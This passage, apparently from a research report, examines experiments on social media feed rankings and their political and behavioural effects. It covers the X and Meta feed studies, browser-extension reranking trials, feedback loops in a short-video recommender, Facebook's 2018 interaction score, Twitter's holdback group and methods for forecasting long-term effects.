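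Messing, a researcher at New York University, had raised a similar possibility about Facebook in a letter to a journal. Its recommendations of friends, pages and groups may polarize people's networks even if the order of posts in the feed has little effect. None of the three Meta experiments reset those networks, so the experiments could have missed a political effect that came through the networks.

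Gauthier and colleagues find further support in studies that paid people to stop using Facebook, which cut them off from the accounts they follow as well as from the ranking. They report that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization, but Cunningham found that this result depended heavily on a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halved and was no longer significant. Neither of the study's two measures of affective polarization showed a significant effect.

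### Two groups that chose their feeds

People in each experiment on X were randomly assigned to keep or change their feed, but the feed they already used determined which experiment they were in. Most of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, whereas the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed may have just kept the default. The chronological group was a little older, more often white and more likely to have a degree (63 against 56 per cent), and more of them used X for hard news.

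The asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance. If switching off undid switching on, the two effects on the index would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05 implied by the published estimates. It is still unclear whether the two groups responded differently because of their history with the algorithm or because they are different kinds of people.

Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on the characteristics they had measured, and the results held. They also found that people who resembled typical chronological users, whether or not they used that feed, did not respond differently. Age, education and similar traits are therefore poor explanations, but these checks cannot rule out traits that the survey did not measure. For example, people who reject a default may like to be in control and may react more strongly to an unfamiliar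 feed. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, as does Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

In the table, people who switched the algorithm on ended up with results close to those of people who had been using it all along. For example, 40.9 per cent of them viewed Zelensky negatively, against 41.0 per cent of those who had stayed on the algorithmic feed. We would expect this if seven weeks were enough to produce most of the effect and the effect then lasted. But the groups might have differed before either of them saw the algorithm, in which case the match is a coincidence.

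In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, Costa asks what several years of use might do if seven weeks can shift opinions. In the same figures, established users of the algorithm were not clearly more conservative than people who had used it for seven weeks, so there is no sign that the effect keeps growing. However, this comparison is between different people, so it cannot settle the question.

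Some reports on the study claim more than its design supports. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes the effects as persisting "even after users return to a chronological feed", but nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The persistence is inferred from the behaviour of people who had used the algorithm before the study began. This inference is reasonable, and the evidence on followed accounts supports it, but no one has yet tested it directly.

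Other experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain praised the study and largely agreed on its limits. Ramón Salaverría of the University of Navarra said that seven weeks could not reveal the effects of years of exposure. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome considered the results complementary to Meta's. He thought the algorithm promoted whatever drew engagement, which in that setting happened to be more conservative, so the same design could favour the left elsewhere. That would be consistent with the average post having 13,212 likes on the algorithmic feed and 2,781 on the chronological one, but the experiment cannot rule out that X favoured conservative posts for other reasons.

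### Testing for effects that outlast their cause

On X, the value of M_g, the difference between a deployed ranking and a reference, depended on which of the same two rankings people had been using before. The algorithm moved the index by +0.12 for people who had been using the chronological feed, but for people who had been using the algorithm, the difference was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. A community that wants its feed not to affect political opinion would find a problem only in the first case. An operator that tested only removing the algorithm could truthfully report no measurable effect, and a regulator might wrongly conclude that the ranking had never had one.

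Removal experiments are still useful for judging a remedy, such as a government requirement that platforms offer chronological feeds, because they show what happens when existing users switch. Judging by the evidence from Meta and X, switching is unlikely to change political attitudes much within a few months. Experiments with rankings designed by researchers have had more success in shifting affective polarization.

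A better test for lasting effects would begin with people who all use a chronological feed, so that every group comes from the same population. Researchers would switch the algorithm on for a random two-thirds of them and, after seven weeks, switch it off again for half of those. If the people whose algorithm was switched on and then off still differed months later from those who had never left the chronological feed, the algorithm's effect would have continued after it was switched off. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a lasting effect of 0.12 standard deviations would take about 1,100 people in each group, and detecting an effect half that size would take about 4,400.

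Experiments with new users would be even more informative because these users have no history with the platform, and Nyhan and colleagues called for such experiments. A holdback group kept since a ranking's launch, as Twitter's was, has a similar advantage.

Bagchi and colleagues note that academics register their plans before an experiment, while platforms register nothing, even when they change the comparison feed. A dated log of the 63 emergency measures would have let the 2020 researchers analyse the weeks before and after each measure separately.

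## Experiments that test a corrected ranking

The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X compared feeds that the platforms could already produce. To find out whether a feed with less hostility or more news would be better, researchers have to test rankings that no platform offers. They can now do this without a platform's help by changing the feeds volunteers see in their browsers. In two such experiments during the 2024 US election campaign, new rankings slightly improved how people felt about the two parties. The larger experiment also slightly worsened people's experience of social media.

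### Changing a feed inside the browser

When someone opens X on a computer, the page requests posts from X's server, which sends back a list. A browser extension can intercept this list before the page displays it. For the larger experiment, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues built an extension that sent the text of the posts to their own server. Software on that server scored the posts, then reordered them, removed some or added others collected in advance. The page displayed the new list in the platform's usual design. Advertisements and posts without text stayed in place.

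Sending posts through a server takes time, and people may use a slow feed less. If the treated groups alone had waited longer, a drop in use caused by the delay could have looked like an effect of the ranking. Stray and colleagues therefore sent the control group's posts through the server too, and set it to return every list after half a second, whether or not the list had been changed.

The extension can rearrange only the posts the platform has sent, usually the first 45 or 50. It can also stop working when a platform redesigns its pages. *Social-Annotate* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which a language model detects the change and repairs the extension. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension for testing posts that should never be published. It displays invented posts within Reddit's pages and stops participants' votes and comments from reaching the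 real site.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the feeds of 1,256 American users of X. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. The study's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw at the start.

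The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserted hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Everyone had three days with an unchanged feed, then seven days of treatment. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees, both in the feed and in a survey the day after the experiment ended.

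| Difference from the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished (both groups) | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, final survey | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger, in the feed (0–100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

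Two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect is much less certain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first group's final survey runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues had planned for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 2 to 2.5 degrees, but an interval this wide implies only about an even chance of detecting a 2-degree shift.

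M_g for warmth is about −2.1 when the reference is a ranking that moves hostile posts down the feed, so X's own ranking did worse by this measure, at least for these participants. They all used X on a computer, two-thirds were Democrats, and politics or social issues made up at least 5 per cent of their feeds. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the shift lasted. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

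### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested five rankings in a much longer experiment, which ran on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Three of the rankings came from a contest they announced in January 2024, with $60,000 in prizes and a panel of academic judges. They chose the other two themselves. Both used software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that partly funded those two tests.

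| Ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defy expectations, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California |
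| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats should find valuable |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15 per cent of the feed |

The first two rankings can disagree about the same posts. Jigsaw's software estimates how strongly a post shows each quality, from 0 to 1. The second ranking combines three averages:

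score = bridging qualities − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Suppose a carefully argued but furious post scores 0.6 for bridging qualities, 0.7 for divisive rhetoric and 0.2 for toxicity, and a milder post scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Uprank Bridging puts the furious post first, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, but the second ranking puts the milder post first, with scores of 0.40 and 0.15.

Diverse Approval is closer to the bridging ranking described earlier, but it used a language model's estimates instead of votes from Republicans and Democrats. The model estimated how interesting an average member of each party would find a post, from 1 to 5, and a post needed at least 3 for both parties to pass. Stray and colleagues did not systematically check these estimates against real people's opinions, so the weak results for this ranking are little evidence of how a ranking based on real users' approval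 would perform.

### From 17,095 installations to 3,739 final surveys

Recruiters had to screen more than a quarter of a million people.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Started the screening survey | 255,449 |
| Eligible | 90,700 |
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Completed the first survey | 16,823 |
| Also kept the extension for at least a week (the sample analysed) | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey before the election | 5,700 |
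| Answered the survey before the inauguration | 3,739 |

Recruitment cost over $400,000, most of which went to finding people. Stray and colleagues suspect that many participants removed the extension because they did not understand when they would be paid.

Everyone's feed stayed unchanged for at least 14 days, so the new rankings cannot have caused the large loss of participants in the first week. That loss still makes the sample unusual, since fewer than one in 25 of the people screened ended up in it. Later losses matter more for the survey results, because the analysis compares each person's later answers with their earlier ones. Only about 53 per cent of the sample answered at least one of the two later surveys, so the findings on attitudes rest on roughly 5,000 of the 9,386 people in the sample.

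### What changed

Across all five rankings, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines the gap in warmth towards the two parties with the gap in how comfortable people are having friends from each. An index of experiences, based on the Neely questions, worsened by 0.038. In this table, an asterisk marks a result significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experiences | Minutes a day on the three platforms |
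|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.30* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.03 |

Two of the five rankings each produced a statistically significant reduction in polarization, but the experiment was too small to show that they worked better than the other three. Add News had the largest estimated benefit for polarization and the largest estimated harm to users' experiences. Stray and colleagues suggest that the harm may have arisen because news can be depressing and because posts from unfamiliar accounts displaced ones people valued. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks like the best candidate for another trial, because it reduced polarization without detectably worsening users' experiences.

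There was no significant change in well-being, empathy with the other side, knowledge of the news, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. Even adding news did not detectably improve people's knowledge of it. General trust in other people, a secondary measure, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

Stray and colleagues report that daily time spent fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. They do not know why X differed.

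### A small effect and large claims

A fall of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 49th percentile. Stray and colleagues instead report that the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party fell by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40, and equate this with reversing two and a half years of rising polarization. This comparison makes a small effect sound large. The 1.5-degree change, taken alone, is also not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. About half of the improvement in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not every community would count as progress.

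In their announcement of the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, they reply that the effect is similar to those of earlier experiments, including Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees. But Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, so the figures are not directly comparable. They also suggest that Meta's 2020 experiments found no effect because those experiments tested different rankings. That may be right, but Meta's experiments could also have missed an effect of 0.027, which is about the smallest they could have detected.

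With ten primary outcomes, there would be a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result even if none of the rankings had any effect, assuming the outcomes were independent. A simple correction lowers the *p*-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The published estimates imply *p*-values of about 0.02 for polarization and 0.002 for experiences, so only the harm to experiences remains significant. However, four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarization and all five estimates show a reduction, which gives some support for a real benefit. The polarization result would not have needed the correction if the researchers had named polarization in advance as the single main outcome.

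According to the paper's subtitle, the intervention reduces polarization "without sacrificing engagement". The trial's registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), listed total time on the three platforms as a primary outcome and comparisons between platforms as a subgroup analysis. Total time fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2 per cent, with a confidence interval running from a loss of nearly 5 per cent to a tiny gain. This is good evidence against a collapse in use, but it does not rule out a loss large enough to matter to a company. The experiment did not measure revenue.

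The rise on X may also be overstated. In the supplement, the time estimates for all five rankings combined are almost identical to those for the two Jigsaw rankings alone, which suggests a mistake. The five separate estimates for X average an increase of only 0.13 minutes, and Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute.

The sample was 62 per cent Democratic. This matters little for polarization, which fell by similar amounts in both parties, but it may matter for the business claim. Republicans spent about 0.7 minutes a day less on the platforms, while Democrats' time barely changed. The difference between the parties is uncertain, but a more balanced sample might have shown a larger drop in time spent. Experiences worsened mainly among Democrats.

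The announcement contrasts the rankings with brief interventions, such as a conversation or a quiz, which reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees before wearing off. It calls the effects of a ranking change "permanent, and potentially compounding". The experiment doesn't establish that the effects last or that they compound. By the final survey, the two Jigsaw rankings had been running for 18 weeks, and the other three for about 14 weeks on X and Reddit and less than 12 on Facebook. The published estimate combines the two later surveys, so it doesn't show whether the effect grew or faded between them. Stray and colleagues also didn't report a survey taken after the extension was removed. Their paper makes the more cautious claim that a platform could keep such a ranking running indefinitely, which is reasonable.

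They expect a larger effect if a platform adopted one of the rankings, for three reasons. The extension did not change feeds on phones, where most social media use happens. Less polarized users might share less polarizing posts with others. Creators would also have a reason to post more constructively. The first reason is the strongest, because participants needed to do only 30 per cent of their social media use on a computer. Creators could instead learn to get good scores from the software while remaining just as divisive, and corrections can backfire as a platform's own system learns from how people's behaviour changes.

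### Choosing a correction

A correction should suit the fault that monitoring has found. Reordering makes sense when a feed already contains enough good material but ranks it too low, and it leaves the other posts available. Chenyan Jia, one of Piccardi's co-authors, told Northeastern University that possible concerns about censorship led the team not to remove any posts. In practice, the difference between reordering and removal can be small, because the team's reordering cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent.

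Adding posts can help when a feed lacks something, such as local news, but the added posts compete for attention with posts from friends. Removing posts is harder to justify and is best kept for content that breaks the law or a clear rule. Even replacing legal political posts with more civil ones takes away posts the reader may have wanted.

User controls, like the personal settings discussed earlier, help when people want different things for themselves but not when the harm falls on others. They also require people to know what to ask for. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often miss gaps in the feeds they define. Someone who asks for no politics, for example, may not realise that this could hide a vote on closing the local school. Popowski and colleagues propose an interview that helps people find such cases before their feed is built.

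Friction slows an action, for instance by asking people whether they want to read an article before they share it. It suits problems caused by hasty sharing. Much of the benefit would go to the sharer's followers, so an experiment that surveyed only the people who saw the prompt would miss that benefit.

A correction that works in one setting can fail in another. In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness*, Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) showed 460 people comments on two newspaper articles. Putting curious comments first made the discussion of a political essay seem more informative and trustworthy. It did not help the discussion of a list of restaurants, where readers wanted recommendations rather than questions.

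Small trials of this kind can catch problems early. According to its announcement, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did no real user testing of its rankings, which might have revealed that some of them made feeds less pleasant. Testing on simulated users first is cheaper. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes tests in which language models act as users while software adds news posts, moves them to the top or shows a celebrity as their author. Showing a false author would deceive people on a real feed, so there is good reason to test that change only on simulated users.

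### Setting the rules before the trial

Anyone testing a correction should decide in advance what would count as success, how much harm is acceptable and when to stop. The registration of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did much of this well, listing the outcomes and survey questions before the new rankings started. But its entry for the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is blank, and its public part contains no harm limit or stopping rule.

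A success measure needs one main outcome, a date and a minimum worthwhile effect. For example, a community might require polarization to fall by at least 0.03 standard deviations after six months. By the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting this takes about 18,000 people in each group, or fewer if the analysis uses people's earlier answers. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a single ranking needed an estimated fall of about 0.033 to reach significance. A ranking with a true effect of 0.027 could therefore reach significance only if chance inflated its estimate, so the estimates of 0.042 and 0.044 are probably too high.

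A trial can find no significant harm simply because it was too small to detect any, so a harm limit requires a different test from the usual one. Suppose the community will accept a worsening of reported experiences by up to 0.05 standard deviations. The trial should then have to show that any worsening is smaller than this, with the whole confidence interval above −0.05. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had no significant effect on experiences, but its interval runs from −0.053 to +0.021, so it would narrowly fail.

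The stopping rule must account for repeated checks. If researchers check five times at equal intervals and stop at the first result with *p* below 0.05, they have a 14 per cent chance of stopping a harmless trial. Requiring *p* below 0.016 at each check lowers this chance to 5 per cent. For severe harms, such as self-harm, a community may prefer more false alarms to a late response. The person who can stop the trial should not be someone who hopes the ranking will succeed.

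The plan should also include a survey a few months after the old ranking returns, to show whether any benefit lasts. This would cost little compared with recruitment.

### Who may decide to shift political feelings

Participants in both experiments had consented to changes in their feeds and could leave, but their consent was incomplete. In the recruitment survey for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the researchers said they were "trying to make a better user experience" and would make "small changes" to what people saw. They did not mention feelings about political parties, presumably because knowing the aim could have influenced people's answers. A university ethics committee approved the study.

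If a platform gave everyone such a ranking, most users would not have agreed even to that much. Piccardi and colleagues' results support the claim that existing rankings already affect political feelings without anybody's consent. That is one defence of changing the ranking for everyone, but it does not give critics of the present ranking the authority to choose the next one. The experiment that added hostile posts also shows that a platform's owner could use the same technique to make people more hostile.

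Stray and colleagues say they want to make political conflict constructive, not eliminate it, but their rankings still involve political judgments. One demotes posts that express moral outrage, although outrage may be the right response to a wrongful conviction. Piccardi and colleagues count opposition to bipartisanship as one of their eight warning signs, yet refusing to compromise with the other party is a legitimate position in a democracy. Their ranking requires four signs before it demotes a post, which gives such posts some protection. Supporters of both parties responded similarly in that experiment, but this doesn't show that the ranking demoted each party's posts equally often.

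Researchers can reasonably test these rankings on volunteers. The decision to make one the default for a whole country needs to come from people who can claim to represent its users, such as a citizens' panel with published terms. They should see the scoring rules, the number of posts demoted on each side and the effects on each group. Users should be able to switch the ranking off.

Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team avoid much of this problem in their next project, GreenEarth, which will let users of the social network Bluesky choose such feeds for themselves. But the people who choose a less divisive feed may be the ones who need it least.

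## Measuring effects over months and years while the system keeps learning

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade people to stop watching and go to sleep. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late. For about a week, the platform promoted the clips between 1 and 5 a.m. to randomly chosen users. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and their total use by 2.18 per cent, and the rise in late-night use lasted at least eight weeks after the campaign ended. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) argue in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that the recommender learned from people's responses to the clips and became better at keeping them watching.

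If they are right, a correction can change the system that delivers it, and a trial that stops when the correction stops may miss much of the correction's effect.

### How a bedtime reminder could keep people up

The platform ranks videos by a personal score. For users in the treatment group, it added a fixed bonus to the reminder clips' scores at night and removed it once one clip had appeared in the user's feed. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, so this was a tiny change. The researchers analysed 100,000 treated users and 100,000 others. A reminder reached 18.5 per cent of the treated users and 2.3 per cent of the others.

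Luo and colleagues propose a mechanism they call *forced exploration*. At first the recommender underestimates how much some people like celebrity videos, so it shows them few. Their behaviour therefore gives the system little evidence of the error, and routine updates leave the ranking as it was. The bonus then puts a celebrity clip in front of them, and some of them respond well to it. Their responses enter the training data, and the updated model recommends more celebrity videos and more of whatever celebrity fans tend to watch. That model stays in use after the campaign ends and the bonus is removed.

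The effects did persist, as these weekly comparisons with the control group show:

| | Campaign week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No significant effect |

The evidence for a lasting rise in total use is fairly weak, because the rise was significant at the 5 per cent level in only three of the eight later weeks. The late-night effect was clear in all eight.

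The mix of recommended videos also changed, and the change lasted. Games, anime and sports, which had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign, gained share, while cars, books and farming lost share. There was no effect on people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., or on live-stream viewing, which is not part of the short-video ranking. The recommender also seemed to adjust most for people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, as the theory predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

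Luo and colleagues consider several other explanations. If the clips had merely been persuasive or novel, they argue, the effect should have faded quickly and stayed close to the clips themselves. A more serious possibility is that the clips worked as advertisements for celebrity content. To test this, the researchers split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people play

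Advertising should raise the share played mainly for celebrity-related videos, but the share rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrity content. Only the recommendations followed that pattern, which suggests that the system had changed its choices.

Random assignment leaves little doubt that the campaign raised late-night use, but the reason is less certain. Celebrity entertainment grew only from 2.03 to 2.06 per cent of recommendations, less than games did. Shifts this small can hardly have kept people awake, so most of the effect would have to come from better choices within each category, which the study infers only indirectly. Habit could also explain the increase. Luo and colleagues reject this explanation because a habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of videos. But the ranking depends partly on the time of day, so someone who gets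 used to staying up late might receive more games for that reason alone.

The effect is also large enough to need replication. Late-night use nearly doubled among people who saw a reminder only because of the campaign, which is a large change to attribute to one short clip.

### Splitting the effect in two

An experiment could separate people's own response from the system's update by adding a third group. This group would see the reminders, but engineers would keep its responses out of the training data. Suppose the groups' late-night use a month later were as follows:

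| Group | Minutes per person per night |
|---|---|
| No reminders | 20 |
| Reminders, responses kept out of training | 19 |
| Reminders, responses used in training | 21 |

People's own response is 19 − 20 = −1 minute. The system's update adds 21 − 19 = 2 minutes, so the total effect is +1 minute. In this example the reminders work on people, but the update more than cancels the benefit. The platform could therefore keep the reminders and exclude the responses from training. If the middle group had also averaged 21 minutes, the whole increase would have come from people's own response, and the platform should drop the reminders.

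Luo and colleagues had no such middle group, so they had to infer the update from changes in the feed. Their control group was also not fully isolated, because parts of the model learn from all users. If treated users' responses changed the control group's recommendations in the same direction, the measured difference would be too small. The researchers expect this spillover to be minor, because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group, the clips made up a tiny part of their feeds, and personal recommendations depend mainly on a user's own history. They treat their estimates as lower bounds, which is reasonable if the shared learning pushed both groups the same way, but the experiment could not check this.

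### When the comparison group learns too

On other systems, shared learning can distort a test badly. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the problem *symbiosis bias*: each version of a ranking learns partly from data that the other version produced. Leaving out a term for the number of items available, their model is:

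outcome for user *i* = direct effect of *i*'s version + Σ_j (w_ij × effect of what the system learns from user *j*)

The weight w_ij is how much user *j*'s behaviour informs user *i*'s recommendations. In the reminder example, suppose the system pools everything it learns and half of users see reminders. The model then receives half of the new evidence it would receive if everybody saw them, which adds one minute to everybody's use. Use in the control group rises from 20 to 21 minutes, while use in the treated group stays at 20 − 1 + 1 = 20. The measured effect would be a one-minute reduction in late-night use, although giving reminders to everybody would increase it by a minute.

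One remedy is to train each version only on data from its own users. Another is *cluster randomisation*, which assigns each group of connected users, such as a region, to a single version. The table applies Brennan and colleagues' formulas to the example, assuming that a fifth of what the system learns for each user comes from other regions.

| Comparison | Measured effect, minutes |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets reminders against nobody does (the true effect) | +1.0 |
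| Users assigned individually, shared training data | −1.0 |
| Users assigned individually, separate training data | 0.0 |
| Whole regions assigned, shared training data | +0.6 |

Training the two versions on separate data helps only partly, because each learns from half as many people as it would after a full release. Completely isolating them is often infeasible, according to *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025).

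Regions work well here because most of the learning stays inside them, but that will not always be true. In Brennan and colleagues' simulations, clustering reduced the bias less than the alternatives did, although it did not introduce a new bias from lack of data. They also examined a test on a large recommender that promoted recent content in randomly chosen countries. Viewing of recent content also rose during the test in countries that did not get the promotion but whose users watched much the same content as users in the treated countries. This suggests that what the system learned in the treated countries carried over to the others, though the researchers acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof.

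Assigning participants in clusters reduces precision, because people in one region resemble each other and share the same news. Suppose 100 regions contain 10,000 participants each, and differences between regions account for 0.1 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The design effect is then 1 + 9,999 × 0.001, or about 11, so the million participants give as much precision as about 91,000 assigned individually.

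### Producers learn as well: Facebook in 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour interaction between friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more value from it. Facebook introduced a score for "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents, states that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Further multipliers depended on how the people knew each other. Without those multipliers, a post with 200 likes would earn 200 points, while one with 20 likes and ten significant comments would earn 320.

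The documents show that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, then wrote to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One Polish party told the company that, by its estimate, the change had led it to make 80 per cent of its posts negative, up from 50 per cent. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, Stars and Stripes (2021) reports, and Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement.

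Facebook's data scientists concluded that the weight on reshares made angry voices more prominent. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. The documents also record benefits. Users found posts from close connections more trustworthy and meaningful, and the change slowed a decline in comments that had worried the company.

Facebook disputed the wider charge. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the narrower claim in the documents is that a new score gave parties and publishers a reason to be nastier. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any such system and that Facebook had a team working to limit the damage.

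The documents suggest the company limited that work. In spring 2020 Facebook removed part of the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health information and in a few countries. An internal memo says Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader change but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction score. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

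The documents suggest cause and effect but do not prove it. The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, and BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the 15-month period began in autumn 2017, with the clashes over Catalan independence and before the ranking changed. The complaints are stronger evidence when taken together, because parties in Poland, Spain, Taiwan and India gave similar accounts and the scoring rule would reward what they described.

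An ordinary A/B test could not have shown whether the score led parties to write nastier posts, because a party writes one post for all its followers and users in both groups would see it. Facebook could have learned more by introducing the score in randomly chosen countries first, then comparing parties' posts there with those elsewhere.

### Holding some users back for years

Twitter created a holdback group in 2016, when it introduced its algorithmic feed. It kept a random 1 per cent of users worldwide on a chronological feed. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4 per cent of users who had the algorithmic feed. Their measure was:

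amplification = (share of the algorithmic group reached ÷ share of the chronological group reached) − 1

If a party's tweets reached 3 per cent of the algorithmic group and 2 per cent of the chronological group, their amplification would be 50 per cent.

The researchers measured the amplification of tweets from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. Germany showed no significant difference. Far-left and far-right parties generally received less amplification than moderate ones, contrary to a common belief. Neither governments nor oppositions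 had a consistent advantage.

Individual politicians' amplification was not significantly related to their party. This can be consistent with the party results because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians each reach a separate 10 per cent of users on the chronological feed, and each reach 20 per cent on the algorithmic one. If their algorithmic audiences are also separate, their combined reach doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, an amplification of 100 per cent. If those audiences are identical, their combined reach stays at 20 per cent, so the pair's amplification is zero even though each politician's is still 100 per cent.

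The findings for American news depended on whose ratings of outlets' political bias the researchers used. With AllSides's ratings, the algorithm amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the right slightly more than the left. With Ad Fontes's ratings, it amplified the partisan left least, and most other differences were small.

This is strong evidence that Twitter's feed widened the right's reach in 2020. It does not show that the system favoured right-wing ideas as such, because parties also use Twitter in different ways. The study also did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed. Huszár and colleagues note that people with chronological feeds saw posts that others had found through the algorithm and shared, which probably made the measured differences too small. They also note that Twitter had used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment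 kept changing, partly in response to the experiment.

A quicker alternative is to compare a person's algorithmic feed with the feed they would have had at that moment without the algorithm, as *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) does for Twitter before it became X. This requires no holdback group, but it doesn't measure how the algorithm changes which accounts people follow. The experiment on X's feed suggested that the algorithm's lasting influence works partly through those accounts.

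### Forecasting from early results

Few operators can wait years before each decision. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts, mostly from large platforms, discussed how companies predict long-term effects from short tests. The participants largely agreed that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs. At Netflix, for example, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95 per cent of 200 tests.

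The size of an effect is harder to predict. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to have half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the remaining gap shrinks by the same proportion each day, a two-week test captures little more than a quarter of the final effect.

These conclusions are less reassuring for a community than for a company. The outcomes were mostly business metrics, such as retention and revenue. The participants also named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions, and many corrections involve such changes. For instance, when Facebook started sending people only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. Companies also tend to stop tests that go badly, so they have little data on how early harms develop.

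A more formal method of prediction uses *surrogates*, early measures that stand in for a late outcome. Analysts take past data on people's early behaviour S, their background characteristics X and their late outcome Y, and estimate the *surrogate index*:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This is the average late outcome for people with a given early behaviour and background. They then compute the index for everyone in a new short experiment:

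estimated long-term effect = average μ under the new ranking − average μ under the old one

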